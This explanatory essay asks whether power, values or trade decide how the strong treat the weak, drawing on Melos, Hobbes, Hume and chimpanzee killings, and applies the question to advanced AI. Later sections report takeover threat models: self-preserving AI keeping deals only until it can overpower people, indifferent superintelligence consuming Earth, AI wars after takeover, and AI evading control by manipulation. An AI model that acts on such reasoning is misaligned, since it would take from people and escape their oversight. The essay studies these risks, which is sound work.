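# Power, values and the treatment of the weak: evidence from animals and human groups, and what it implies for humans and AI

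## The question and how it can be tested

Stronger parties treat weaker ones in very different ways. People pamper some animals and confine others in sheds. Large states have annexed some small neighbours and traded peacefully with others. There are three competing explanations for these differences. The first is that the strong do whatever the gap in power lets them do. The second is that treatment depends on what the strong value, above all whether they care about the weak. The third is that it depends on what the two sides can gain from dealing with each other, together with the laws and customs that make such dealings reliable. Which explanation is right is an old question about animals, conquest and slavery. It now applies to advanced AI too, because people may one day be the weaker party.

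All three explanations came up in an exchange on 10 March 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"*, had argued that AI systems with aims unlike ours could live lawfully alongside people. Alexander Herwix (posting as alexherwix), listed by the University of Cologne as a postdoctoral researcher in information systems, pointed to factory-farmed animals. He wrote that the argument from mutual benefit no longer holds once one side is far stronger and the two sides need different things. Dogs and cats have done well, but only by adapting to what people want.

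Barnett replied that animals have no place in human society, share no law or culture with people and cannot make contracts, and that these differences were enough to explain how people treat them. He argued that anyone who attributed this treatment solely to power would have to explain why the strong do not regularly take the property of retired people or small nations. Herwix replied that he had never said "solely". He thought human checks and balances had developed among people whose values and interests overlapped considerably. Much stronger AI systems, he argued, would cooperate while it suited them, and after that "only their values can keep them in check in the long run".

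Barnett's question weakens the claim that power alone decides how the weak are treated, a claim Herwix did not hold. It does less to settle what decides instead. A pensioner may be frail, but she has police, courts, relatives and a vote. Her safety could be explained by the strength of the state on her side, by institutions such as the courts, or by values that would make most people ashamed to rob her. All three explanations fit the case, so choosing between them requires more precise definitions.

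### The terms

A *power asymmetry* is a gap between two parties in their ability to impose costs on each other and to resist them. It is a property of the pair, since the same person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another. The sociologist Richard Emerson made this point in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), where he criticised researchers for ranking people as "powerful" in general. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome. Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, cites a similar definition from John French, in which A's power over B on a matter of opinion is the greatest force A can exert minus the greatest resistance B can offer.

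*Dependence* is the extent to which the stronger party needs something that only the weaker party's continued cooperation or existence supplies. For Emerson, A's dependence on B depends on how much A wants what B supplies and how hard it would be for A to get it elsewhere. He also equated A's power over B with B's dependence on A. That works if fear counts as dependence, since a person under threat depends on the other to be left in peace. Here it is better to treat need and threat separately, because they can disappear at different times. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) does this in a formal model, where people have leverage over an AI either because it needs what they supply or because they can impose losses on it in a conflict.

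*Institutions* are laws, courts and settled norms that penalize mistreatment or make cooperation reliable. They often work through a *sanction*, a penalty that the weaker party, or someone acting for it, can impose after mistreatment. Most of the pensioner's protection comes from institutions, and very little from her own strength.

*Values* are what a party cares about for its own sake, which may include the welfare of others. *Shared values* are aims or norms that two parties agree on. People often confuse the two. Barnett distinguished between an AI that does what a person wants because it gains from the deal and one that does so because it has the same values as that person. A commenter, skluug, replied that this leaves out a third motive, which is care for the person. A father might drive his son to a political rally because he believes in the cause, or because he loves his son, whatever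 he thinks of the cause.

Shared aims or norms do not always protect the weak. Two heirs who want the same house share an aim, and it brings them into conflict. Agreement on norms can protect a weaker party if the norms cover it, but slaveholders' agreement with one another that property was sacred did not make the people they owned any safer. A stronger party can also care about a weaker one without sharing its aims or norms, as a dog's owner may care a great deal about the dog. *Care weight* protects the weak directly. It is how much the stronger party counts a unit of harm to the weaker party against a unit of its own gain. A weight of zero is indifference, a weight of one is full impartiality, and a sadist's weight is negative.

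Most people give a stranger's welfare a weight somewhere between zero (no concern) and one (as much concern as for their own). Barnett pointed out that a restaurant's cook and customer serve each other through trade without sharing each other's values, and concluded that humans are largely "misaligned" with each other but mostly at peace anyway. Steven Byrnes replied that people do care less about a random stranger than about themselves, but most have no wish for the stranger to suffer. He thought nobody had measured where people fall on that scale well enough to base an argument on it. The restaurant example therefore cannot show that trade keeps the peace when the parties don't care about each other at all.

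### A simple choice rule

The following rule puts the pieces together. It is an illustration made for the present purpose, with invented numbers, and comes from no published study. The strong party takes what it wants by force if

G > D + pC + wH

where G is its gain from taking, D its gain from dealing peacefully, p the chance that it suffers a sanction, C the cost of that sanction, w its care weight and H the harm that taking does to the weaker party. Dependence and the prospect of trade enter through D, the weaker party's means of retaliation and its protectors through p and C, and care through w. Institutions can raise D, p and C together.

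Let G be 100, D 40, p 0.5, C 80, w 0.05 and H 200. The right side is then 40 + 40 + 10 = 90, which is less than 100, so the strong party takes. The table changes one or two terms at a time and keeps G, C and H fixed.

| Case | D | p | w | Right side | Does it take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 90 | Yes |
| Sanction more likely | 40 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 114 | No |
| More care | 40 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 110 | No |
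| No sanction | 40 | 0 | 0.05 | 50 | Yes, unless w exceeds 0.3 |
| No sanction, no gain from dealing | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 10 | Yes, unless w exceeds 0.5 |

In the starting case, a slightly better court or a slightly kinder strong party is enough to prevent taking. The strong party holds back when its care weight satisfies w > (G − D − pC)/H. This threshold is 0.1 in the starting case, rises to 0.3 when nobody can punish the strong party, and reaches 0.5 when it also has nothing to gain from dealing. Restraint therefore depends more on values as power grows. If greater power also doubles what the strong party can gain by taking, the last threshold rises to 1, and the strong party would have to count the other side's losses as fully as its own gains.

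That conclusion has two exceptions. First, if the strong party wants little of what the weak have, G is small, and even indifference may do no harm. Second, even a low care weight rules out terrible acts for modest rewards. At w = 0.05, with no sanction and no trade, a harm of 2,000 outweighs any gain below 100. The commenter titotal made a related point to Barnett, that an AI could be safe to trade with even if it was far from sharing human values, as long as its values kept it from killing anyone.

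The last row has a close counterpart in the model by Mohseni. His AI puts weight α on human welfare and 1 − α on its own goal. Suppose it needs nothing from people and they cannot hurt it. People can then stay as well off as they were before AI only if

α/(1 − α) ≥ κx/b

This is his condition rearranged, where x is the share of all resources that people need for this, b is their welfare at that level, and κ is how much of its goal the AI gets from each unit of resources. The left side corresponds to w, κx is what the AI gives up by leaving people that share, and b is the harm if it takes everything, so care must again be at least G/H. If a more capable AI gets ten times as much from each unit while b and x stay the same, the weight it needs is ten times as large. Mohseni's strongest claim, that the care required approaches perfect alignment, depends on the premise that the AI's goals are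 insatiable. If the goal is satiable, the requirement stays bounded. He also warns that any particular figure for α depends on the units chosen for the two payoffs, and so does any figure for w.

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) sets the care weight at zero for a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task, with aims its makers did not intend) and looks for what else might restrain it. In his simplest case, people can punish theft but will do so only if that leaves them better off than accepting the loss. So p depends on whether the weaker party would gain by retaliating, as well as on whether it can. When punishment would not work, Thompson finds that a patient superintelligence may still hold back because people could flee to a rival or would produce less after being robbed. In terms of the rule, a far-sighted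 party subtracts those future losses from G.

The forum dispute is mostly about the size of the terms in this rule. The commenter harfe gave Barnett the example of an AI that wants only paperclips and might expect 10^18 of them from honest work and 10^22 from taking over the world. Even at a one-in-ten chance of success, takeover is then worth a thousand times more. Barnett replied that he saw no reason to expect such a gap. War is costly even between very unequal sides, and the United States seems better off buying the resources of small nations than occupying them. Herwix and Barnett could both accept the inequality. They disagree about whether D and pC will stay large when one side is a superintelligence, which reasoning about the formula can't settle.

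### Telling the causes apart

Good behaviour alone shows only that the right side was greater than G. If two strong parties in the example each face a sanction with probability 0.8, and one has a care weight of zero and the other 0.35, their right sides are 104 and 174. Both deal peacefully, so an onlooker can't tell them apart. If the sanction is removed, the totals fall to 40 and 110. The indifferent party then takes, because its total is below G, while the caring one still deals peacefully.

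Useful evidence has to imitate that step. One kind holds values fixed and varies power. An experimenter can have similar people divide money with a partner who can refuse or retaliate in some rounds but not in others. If people give much less when the partner can't do either, most of their generosity came from fear. The other kind holds power fixed and varies values. People have almost complete power over pigs, dogs and laboratory mice, so differences in how they treat these animals cannot come from the animals' strength. The differences may still come from D, because a dog offers company that its owner wants, and the comparison has to allow for that. The same difficulty arises in another of Herwix's comments, which attributes the decline of insects to people neither caring about them nor depending on them, since either would explain the decline.

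A separate comparison is needed to test whether the strong treat the weak well because they gain from dealing with them. In early 2025, Barnett returned to animals in *AI welfare vs. AI rights* and its comments, arguing that people exploit them largely because animals cannot communicate well enough to negotiate or trade. A reader replied with two cases in which treatment does not follow the ability to bargain. Americans enslaved people with whom they could talk and make agreements, and adults look after newborn babies, who can do neither. Barnett answered that language makes a bargain possible but does not guarantee it, and that institutions then determine whether the strong choose it. That is a fair answer about slavery, but it does not explain the treatment of babies. Adults seem to look after them because they care about them, though parents who neglect a child also face legal penalties.

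Such comparisons are hard to interpret, partly because power may itself change values. Care weight resembles what psychologists call the welfare tradeoff ratio, the weight a person gives another's welfare relative to their own. According to the review *How the mind makes welfare tradeoffs*, that ratio depends on kinship, the other's value as a cooperator and the other's formidability. If so, people care less about those who cannot hurt them, and w falls along with p. *Cognitive foundations for helping and harming others* tests the hypothesis that the ratio also reflects who else is watching, in which case apparent care could be partly a response to possible sanctions. If losing all fear of sanctions also halved the care weight of the caring party above, to 0.175, its right side would drop to 75 and it would take. An onlooker would wrongly conclude that it had never cared.

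Values can shift on the weaker side too. Emerson described how people in a dependent position reduce the pain of obeying by changing what they want, and he gave the "painless" loss of freedom among members of low castes as a possible example. The power gap may therefore produce harmony between strong and weak, and shared values may be a poor sign that the weak are doing well. In the thread under Barnett's post, Herwix imagined AI systems changing human values to fit their own, much as people have done with dogs.

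The other obstacle is that historical cases are not random, since the strong chose whom to attack. When a treaty with a weak nation held, the reason may be that the nation was hard to conquer or useful, or that its neighbour's politics happened to favour it. Maxwell Tabarrok cited the European conquests in the Americas as evidence against Barnett: Europeans could have bought large tracts of land for small amounts of manufactured goods, but often took it by force anyway. Tabarrok also noted that the two sides had no common language, which made trade harder. The wide power gap therefore coincided with a low D, and we can't tell from this case which of them mattered more. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning power at random, but their stakes are usually small, and participants go home afterwards under the protection of the law.

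## The view that power decides

On this view, the strong take from the weak whenever resistance would do them little harm, and their principles make no lasting difference. In terms of the rule above, the sanction term pC shrinks as the power gap widens, the gains from dealing often shrink too, and the care weight is too small or too unstable to make up for the loss. The best-known statement of the view dates from 416 BC, when Athens sent a fleet against Melos, a Spartan island colony that had tried to stay neutral in the war between Athens and Sparta.

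### Justice between equals

Thucydides, in *The Peloponnesian War*, puts the Athenian force sent to Melos at 38 ships and roughly 3,400 soldiers. Before attacking, the generals sent envoys, who declined to claim any right to the island. The envoys said that questions of right arise only between equals in power, and that otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". They offered to let Melos keep its land if it became an ally and paid tribute, but the Melians asked to stay neutral. Since the envoys would discuss only interests, the Melians argued that Athens might one day fall and need others to treat it fairly, and that attacking a neutral would turn every other neutral into an enemy. The envoys replied that their subjects would take a free island as a sign of Athenian weakness. They also said that by a law of nature people "rule wherever they can", and that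 the Melians would do the same with the same power.

The Melians refused, trusting in luck and in help from Sparta, which never came. They surrendered the following winter after a siege and some treachery inside the walls. The Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children as slaves and settled 500 colonists on the island.

The envoys' most important claim here is that anyone with Athens' power would have done what Athens did. If so, Athenian values explain nothing about its conduct. A single massacre can't establish that claim, and the envoys' own reasons involved more than the difference in power. They said they feared a revolt by their subjects more than defeat by Sparta, so they attacked Melos partly because Athens was vulnerable elsewhere. They also preferred tribute to slaughter. The speeches are weak evidence, much weaker than the island's fate, because Thucydides composed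 them himself, as he explains early in the work.

Thomas Hobbes, who translated Thucydides into English, argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that roughly equal power can lead people to make peace. He held that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. At first this equality leads to conflict, because people of similar ability have similar hopes of getting what they want. They compete, and each has reason to strike first. But nobody is strong enough to be safe, so everyone also has reason to want peace. Each can gain by giving up the freedom to take what he likes, if the others do the same and a ruler punishes those who cheat.

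That argument gives no reason for restraint to a party that nobody can kill. Hobbes accepted this. He based God's right to rule on irresistible power and wrote that a man with such power would have had no reason not to rule everyone as he saw fit. No individual comes close to having it, since even a tyrant can be poisoned or killed in his sleep, but an army facing a small island comes closer.

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined a rational species living among people, so weak in body and mind that it could not resist them or ever make them feel its resentment. He concluded that people would owe these creatures "gentle usage" out of humanity but would not owe them justice, and that the creatures could have no rights or property that people had to respect.

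Hume had already argued that rules of justice exist only because they are useful, and that they lapse where they have no use, as in a world of limitless plenty or a city starving under siege. He then claimed that such rules would be useless between people and the weaker species, because people's power over them is so secure that "no inconvenience ever results from the exercise of" it. This step rests on power, and it works only if "useful" means useful to the strong. The creatures themselves would find property rules very useful, and Hume can leave out their interest only because they can't make anyone attend to it. Hume would answer that justice serves society, and that society requires some degree of equality. But this defines society in a way that already excludes those with far less power, and a reader who counts usefulness to everyone affected can accept his premise that justice depends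 on usefulness and still reject his conclusion.

Only wH is then left in the choice rule, because the creatures can neither punish people nor withhold anything people would trade for. Hume made the same point when he called compassion and kindness the "only check" on what people would do. His example therefore supports a mixed view, in which the power gap removes justice and the values of the strong then determine how the creatures are treated.

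He thought that animals were plainly in this position. European colonists, he wrote, were "tempted" by their superiority to imagine that Native Americans were in it too, and threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". The word "imagine" suggests that he thought they were mistaken. His example counts against the hope that kindness will take over where justice stops, because the colonists abandoned both. He also wrote that men acting together were strong enough to keep women in something like slavery, and in many nations did, but that women could usually "break the confederacy" through charm and tact. This was far too optimistic at a time when English law gave a husband control of most of his wife's property. His argument is still useful, because a dominant group's power depends on staying united, and a weaker party can sometimes gain by dividing it.

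### When killing is cheap

Chimpanzees offer a simpler test than human history, where power is mixed with law, religion and much else. The primatologist Richard Wrangham set out the *imbalance-of-power hypothesis* in *Evolution of Coalitionary Killing* (1999). Members of a chimpanzee community travel in parties that keep splitting and merging, so a large party of males sometimes meets a neighbour who is alone. Several attackers can then hold the victim down and kill it at little risk to themselves. Wrangham proposed that natural selection has favoured males who attack in such conditions, because each death weakens a rival group and may bring the killers more land, food or mates. The hypothesis requires both hostility between the groups and an imbalance large enough that the attackers risk little by killing.

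*Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies* (Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, 2014) tested this kind of explanation against the rival view that human disturbance, such as deforestation or feeding by researchers, causes the killings. The team, which included Wrangham, pooled records from 18 chimpanzee communities over five decades. They counted 152 killings in 15 of the communities, of which 58 were observed, 41 were inferred from evidence and 53 were only suspected. In the 99 observed or inferred killings, 62 victims came from a different community than their attackers, although chimpanzees seldom meet outsiders. In the 30 attacks between communities for which the researchers knew the numbers on both sides, the median ratio of attackers to defenders was 8:1, with a range from 1:1 to 32:1.

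Killings were more frequent where there were more males and where chimpanzees lived more densely, while human disturbance had no clear effect. The data supported a model with those two factors 6.8 times as strongly as a model based on human impacts, although the result for density weakened when the team added suspected killings or data on bonobos. The eight-to-one ratio fits Wrangham's hypothesis well, but it describes only encounters that ended in a death. Showing that the imbalance caused the killing would also require the ratios in encounters that ended peacefully. The effect of male numbers is ambiguous too because, as Wilson and colleagues note, more males may mean more fighting power or more competition for mates.

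A newer study measured what chimpanzees gained from killing their neighbours. Between 1998 and 2008 the chimpanzees of Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, killed 21 members of neighbouring groups. In 2009 they moved into land where 13 of the victims had lived, expanding their territory by 22%. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compares the three years before the expansion with the three years after it. Births rose from 15 to 37, and an infant's chance of dying before the age of three fell from 41% to 8%. Fruit was no more plentiful after the expansion than before, so a run of good fruit years is an unlikely explanation. However, the study covers only one community before and after one expansion, with no comparison group.

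Wood and colleagues suggest that infants also survived better because the weakened neighbours could kill fewer of them. If so, the attackers gained land and left their neighbours less able to retaliate. The anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson still attributes such violence to human influence (*Chimpanzees, War, and History*, 2023). Ngogo is a difficult case for his view, because nobody fed these chimpanzees and their forest is relatively undisturbed.

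The Ngogo community then split. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 years of observations to trace how two clusters that had mixed freely began to avoid each other in 2015 and were separate groups by 2018. Over the next seven years, members of one group attacked the other 24 times and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants. Another 14 adolescent or adult males from the attacked group disappeared without having shown signs of illness, according to Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a 'civil war'*. Later deaths brought the confirmed toll to 28, according to Prothom Alo's *Scientists stunned as chimpanzees turn on friends in killing spree*.

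The Western group, which did the killing, was the smaller one. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026) lists 83 chimpanzees in the Western group and 107 in the Central group. *When grooming stalls*, a study of communication in the same population, followed 15 Western males and 27 Central males. This doesn't refute Wrangham's hypothesis, because it concerns the numbers present at an encounter, and a small community can still catch a lone neighbour. But the larger group could presumably have done the same, so total numbers don't explain why only the Western group killed.

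Bonobos, which are as closely related to people as chimpanzees are, hardly ever kill each other. Wilson and colleagues found a single suspected case in 92 years of combined observation of four communities. They suggest that bonobos' surroundings let them spend more time together, so fewer are alone and exposed. That explanation fits the power view. But *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* notes that bonobos often spend long periods with members of other groups, and the incident it describes shows that they are capable of deadly violence. The most useful thing to know would be how often bonobos meet outsiders they heavily outnumber and leave them alone.

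### Applying the argument to AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) expect AI systems that try to preserve themselves to emerge, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. While such an AI is useful to people and too weak to overpower them, both sides may gain from a deal. The deal would probably last only until the AI could take over, since people who can switch it off remain a threat to it. They argue that agreements between people tend to hold when neither side can be sure of winning a fight. For example, two states that can destroy each other with nuclear weapons have a stable reason for peace, but they lose it if one finds a reliable way to destroy the other first.

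This is Hobbes's argument with states and machines in place of individuals. Bengio and colleagues also point out that an AI can run as many copies of itself as it has computers for. A plot against one copy would leave the others running, so the AI might not have the kind of vulnerability that made Hobbes's people equal.

They then turn to ecology, writing that a predator cannot hunt its prey to extinction because it needs the prey to survive. This is a case of dependence, since rabbits pose no threat to foxes, and foxes don't hold back but starve when rabbits run short. Bengio and colleagues think an invasive species is the closer parallel. Predator and prey live in different ways, whereas companies design AI systems to do what people do, so AI and people would compete for the same niche. A newcomer can make a native species dwindle by outcompeting it, without ever hunting it. People are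 driving many species to extinction without meaning to, and an AI could likewise ruin people without any hostility, by using the land and energy they live on. In the choice rule, G is then large, and D falls towards zero as the AI takes over the work people did for it.

The comparison shows how this could happen better than it shows how likely it is. Ecologists generally reserve the word "invasive" for introduced species that spread and do damage, so the examples leave out those that did little harm. Plants and animals also can't sign contracts, and nobody designs them to care about their neighbours. Bengio and colleagues agree that benevolent AI would be desirable, but they doubt that current training methods can produce it. They conclude that people should either not build superintelligent agents or first find a way to make them safe by design. Their case therefore depends on a claim about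 values as well as one about power.

### Why some of the weak and not others

The main difficulty for the power view is that a wide gap in power lets the strong mistreat everyone on the weaker side at little risk or effort, yet they mistreat only some of them. Wilson and colleagues report that chimpanzee attackers sometimes tore an infant from its mother and left her alive, though they seemed able to kill her as well. Males who meet unfamiliar females tend to be peaceful towards those with the swellings that signal fertility and are more likely to attack the others, according to *Close encounters of the friendly kind*, a review of peaceful meetings between primate groups. For two decades, the Ngogo chimpanzees had daily chances to gang up on companions they killed only later.

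Human cases look similar, in that power alone can't explain why equally helpless victims were treated differently. Eleven years before Melos, Athens crushed a revolt in the city of Mytilene and voted to kill all its men. The assembly changed its mind the next day, and Athens executed only those it held most responsible, about a thousand people. Melos could have paid tribute and survived. People have the same power over pigs as over dogs but treat them differently. European settlers traded with some Native American peoples for generations before taking their land.

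A defender of the view can reply that it concerns how secure the weak are, not how the strong will behave on a given day. If a party that nobody can punish treats the weak well, it can stop at any time, and they can do nothing about it. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the strong party's interests or leaders change enough for it to attack. The weak party's chance of getting through 50 years unharmed is then 0.98^50, or about 36%, and a single attack can destroy it, as happened to Melos. The Ngogo split fits this pattern, since the violence followed changes in the male hierarchy and the deaths of several males who may have linked the two clusters, none of which the victims could have prevented.

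From the results of Wood and colleagues, a defender of this view can also argue that power in time shapes what the strong want. The Ngogo males fathered all the infants born in their community, so the killers shared in the extra births. If attacking weak neighbours regularly gives the attackers more offspring, selection will spread the inclination to attack. But one expansion by one community is weak evidence for so general a claim, and the bonobos are evidence against it.

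The argument about security is stronger, but how much danger it implies depends on the yearly risk. If that risk is 0.1% instead of 2%, the weak party has about a 95% chance of lasting 50 years. The power gap makes an attack possible but doesn't determine the yearly risk. A strong party that cares steadily about the weak might keep the risk low for a very long time, while one that spares them only because they are useful may attack as soon as they stop being useful.

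## The view that values decide

People who think that values decide start from the danger that the weak may stop being useful, and their argument has four steps.

1. A strong party that could gain by taking from a weaker one holds back only if it fears a cost, would lose a benefit, or objects to the taking itself.
2. If nobody can punish it, it has no cost to fear.
3. If it needs nothing from the weaker party, it has no benefit to lose.
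4. If it still holds back, its own aims must be the reason.

Hume's weak species is in this position, where only wH counts against G. The conclusion is more limited than it looks, because "aims" covers more than kindness. For example, a strong party might leave the weak alone out of religious duty. The argument also can't show that any party will ever be free of both fear and need.

*Veganism is Necessary*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, gives a reason to expect that advanced AI will produce such a party. Intelligence helps an agent gain power, and power can be used to gain more intelligence, so the gaps between agents widen until nobody can challenge those at the top. Rulers have tolerated ordinary people's freedom partly because they feared revolt and needed skilled workers. Once both reasons disappear, people stay free only if the rulers value that freedom for its own sake. The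 rulers could be people with obedient AI systems, which the essay considers worse than rule by an AI, since a cruel person might torment others, while a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would have no reason to.

The essay concludes that the rulers would need a general concern for powerless beings, of the kind that leads some people to give up meat. A commenter replied that a narrower concern would be enough. If engineers can make an AI care about the flourishing of every human, it need not also care about every weaker creature. The essayist agreed that this was possible but doubted that the people able to buy such an AI would ask for it.

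### People who cannot fight back

Some people are already helpless. Newborns can't retaliate, and neither can people with very severe mental disabilities or advanced dementia. Many of them will never repay what others spend on them. Yet most countries treat killing them as a serious crime, and families and governments put a great deal of money and work into keeping them alive.

A rival explanation is that these people, like the pensioner, have protectors, such as parents, other relatives and voters who support laws against abuse. This explains why an attacker holds back, but not why the protectors help, since the baby can't punish its parents for neglect or reward a voter for a good law.

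Self-interest might be part of the answer. Most voters expect to grow old and know that an accident could disable them, so they may see these laws as insurance. This explains the protection of old people well. It explains the protection of babies less well, because no voter will be a baby again, and it is weakest for people who were disabled from birth and have no family, though the law still forbids killing them. A defender of this explanation could reply that any exception might eventually extend to the voters themselves. But voters have also supported protection for strangers whose fate they could never share, as many did in Britain's campaign against slavery.

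In much of ancient Greece and Rome, parents could lawfully abandon an unwanted newborn. Newborns are no more powerful today, so a change in their power can't explain why the law now protects them. A change in values is a plausible explanation, although parents then were also much poorer and had less reliable contraception.

Nazi Germany is a harder case for the view that relatives are enough to protect the weak. Between January 1940 and August 1941, the state gassed about 70,000 patients from psychiatric hospitals and care homes. Many had families, and officials lied to them about the causes of death. Hitler stopped the gassings after word had spread and a Catholic bishop, Clemens von Galen, had denounced the killings from the pulpit. But doctors went on killing patients by starvation and drug overdoses. The regime's secrecy suggests that it feared public anger, so the patients' protectors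 had some power, but not enough to save most of the victims from a government that saw no value in their lives.

Helpless people therefore seem safe when someone who cares about them is strong enough to protect them. A baby's protectors are adults, who are about as strong as any attacker. People facing a superintelligence would have no protectors of comparable strength unless another powerful AI cared about them.

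### Indifference in a superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence could kill everyone without hating anyone. *The Problem* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work, compares people in this position to crabgrass on a construction site. Builders destroy the crabgrass because they want to use the ground, not because they dislike the plant, much as people who clear a forest for farmland seldom hate the animals living in it.

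MIRI expects an AI with almost any goal to want the land, water and sunlight that people live on. It might also want people out of the way because they could build a second superintelligence with different goals. Even an AI that saw people as no threat could expand its industry so fast that waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an indifferent AI could mine asteroids and use the Earth too, provided it gains more energy from the Earth than it uses to take it. Even if it left the Earth alone, surrounding the Sun with collectors would freeze the planet. Soares also discusses horses, whose numbers fell sharply once cars replaced them. Those that remain are mostly there because some people like horses. He thinks people would be safe with an AI that liked having them around in the same way, but he doesn't think anyone knows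 how to build one.

The worry about a second superintelligence is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If people can build a dangerous rival, they still have some power, and the AI would be attacking them out of fear. Even an AI that cared about them a little might do that. An AI far beyond human reach would have less to fear, so this reason for killing people would be weaker.

In a 2016 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan objected to an earlier version of Yudkowsky's case. Yudkowsky had stressed that AI would not automatically be nice, and Caplan answered that no creature or group is automatically nice, including humanity. He accepted that AI systems had some real chance of being dangerous, mainly because governments would deliberately make them dangerous, but he found this no scarier than the nasty governments that already exist. The comparison is reassuring only while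 AI systems have the same weaknesses as governments, which need taxpayers and soldiers and must fear other governments.

### How little care would be enough

The Earth is a tiny part of what a superintelligence could use, so a superintelligence might give up almost nothing by sparing it. In an essay first posted on Twitter, Yudkowsky put the Earth's share of the Sun's light at about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or less than half a billionth. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose that share of the light if it left a gap for the Earth. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Yudkowsky's point is that Arnault still won't send you that amount.

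A commenter noted that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, more than a million times $77. This is a good objection to the idea that rich agents give nothing away, but Yudkowsky was arguing only that Arnault would have to want to give you $77, however easily he could afford it. Yudkowsky was answering people who thought the size of the solar system would protect humanity even from an AI with no concern for it.

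Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, thinks an AI might well want to spare people. In a long comment under Soares's post, he guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Sparing people would mainly delay the AI, because it would have to build more slowly to keep the Earth habitable. He put this delay at closer to a month than a year. Galaxies move out of reach as the universe expands, but very slowly. If each year's delay lost one part in ten billion of what the AI could ever reach, a month's delay would lose less than one part in a hundred billion.

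Christiano then compared these costs with what people spend on things they barely care about. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would pay far more than that to preserve a landscape or to respect gods they don't believe in. He sees training as a messy way of forming preferences that might easily leave an AI caring at least a little about the civilization that built it.

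To apply the care threshold from the choice rule to these numbers, let s be the share of its resources that an AI gives up by sparing people. Let v be the value it puts on their survival, as a share of the value it gets from using all its resources for other goals. If that value is proportional to the resources used, the AI spares people when v > s. With Yudkowsky's figure for s, a v of one in a million is about 2,200 times the threshold, while a v of one in a trillion is about 450 times too small.

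Conflict between AI systems can change this. Christiano thinks a war among them is the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover, because a lead of even a few days could decide which system gets most of the resources. Suppose that sparing people lowers an AI's chance of winning by one percentage point. Then s is about 0.01, and a care weight of one in a million is 10,000 times too small for the AI to spare them. Partly for this reason, he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50%, though he objected to treating their deaths as nearly certain.

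Yudkowsky and Soares have a different reply to the hope that an AI would care a little about people. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book, they argue that an AI could care about people in many ways, few of which would be good for them. An AI that wants "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. It might hold people forever to the moral views of the 2020s. It might also keep people alive but alter them to suit its other preferences, much as a conservationist might remove the nastier parasites from nature.

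These examples show that a tiny care weight guarantees very little, but they are weaker evidence that bad kinds of care are more likely than good ones. Someone who wants to help a stranger can ask what the stranger wants, and can stop if the stranger objects. People can speak, so an AI that cared even slightly about their wishes could easily learn that they didn't want to be altered. Leaving them alone would also require much less understanding than running their lives. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that an AI would treat an objection as a reason to stop only if it already cared about people's wishes in the right way.

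Both sides agree that an AI with no concern for people would be deadly if it could use everything they need. They disagree about how likely training is to produce concern for actual people. Humans are the only highly intelligent beings available to study, and they often care a little about much weaker creatures. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that humans pick up all sorts of minor concerns because of peer pressure and a tribal past. But companies train AI systems on human writing and reward them for seeming kind, which could produce some real kindness or just a convincing imitation. Measuring the values current language models express can't settle this, because an AI may behave differently once nothing constrains it.

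An entirely selfish AI might also spare people to protect its reputation. One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay suggested that a superintelligence can't rule out meeting another one, and that destroying its creators would make it look like a bad partner. Another replied that people would count for no more than rocks in such dealings because they couldn't negotiate. Whether sparing people would help the AI's reputation depends on the other superintelligence's values, which nobody knows.

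### Hinton's AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed in August 2025 that developers give AI systems "maternal instincts". According to Matt Egan's *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* (2025), he told a conference in Las Vegas that trying to keep AI submissive would fail because systems much smarter than people would find ways around any control. He said they might manipulate adults as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. Like Bengio and colleagues, he expected a smart AI to try to stay alive, and he also expected it to seek more control (Fortune, 2025).

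Hinton could think of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one: a baby and its mother. He wanted AI systems to care about people as a mother cares about her baby. He has since repeated the idea, and TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". He also admitted that he didn't know how to build such systems.

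Hinton's example does not depend on values alone. Egan reports that Hinton himself mentioned that mothers have instincts to look after their babies but also face social pressure to do so. An AI more powerful than everyone else would face no such pressure. Mothers also tend to care far more about their own children than about other people's, and an AI that felt this way about its owner could be very dangerous to everyone else.

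Hinton thought that most caring AI systems would choose to keep their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. MIRI similarly argues that an AI will resist changes to any goal, because the change would make that goal harder to achieve. If so, both early care and early indifference may last. Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. They doubt that, even if developers managed to make an immature AI want to do what people mean, this motive would survive once the AI began to reflect and modify itself.

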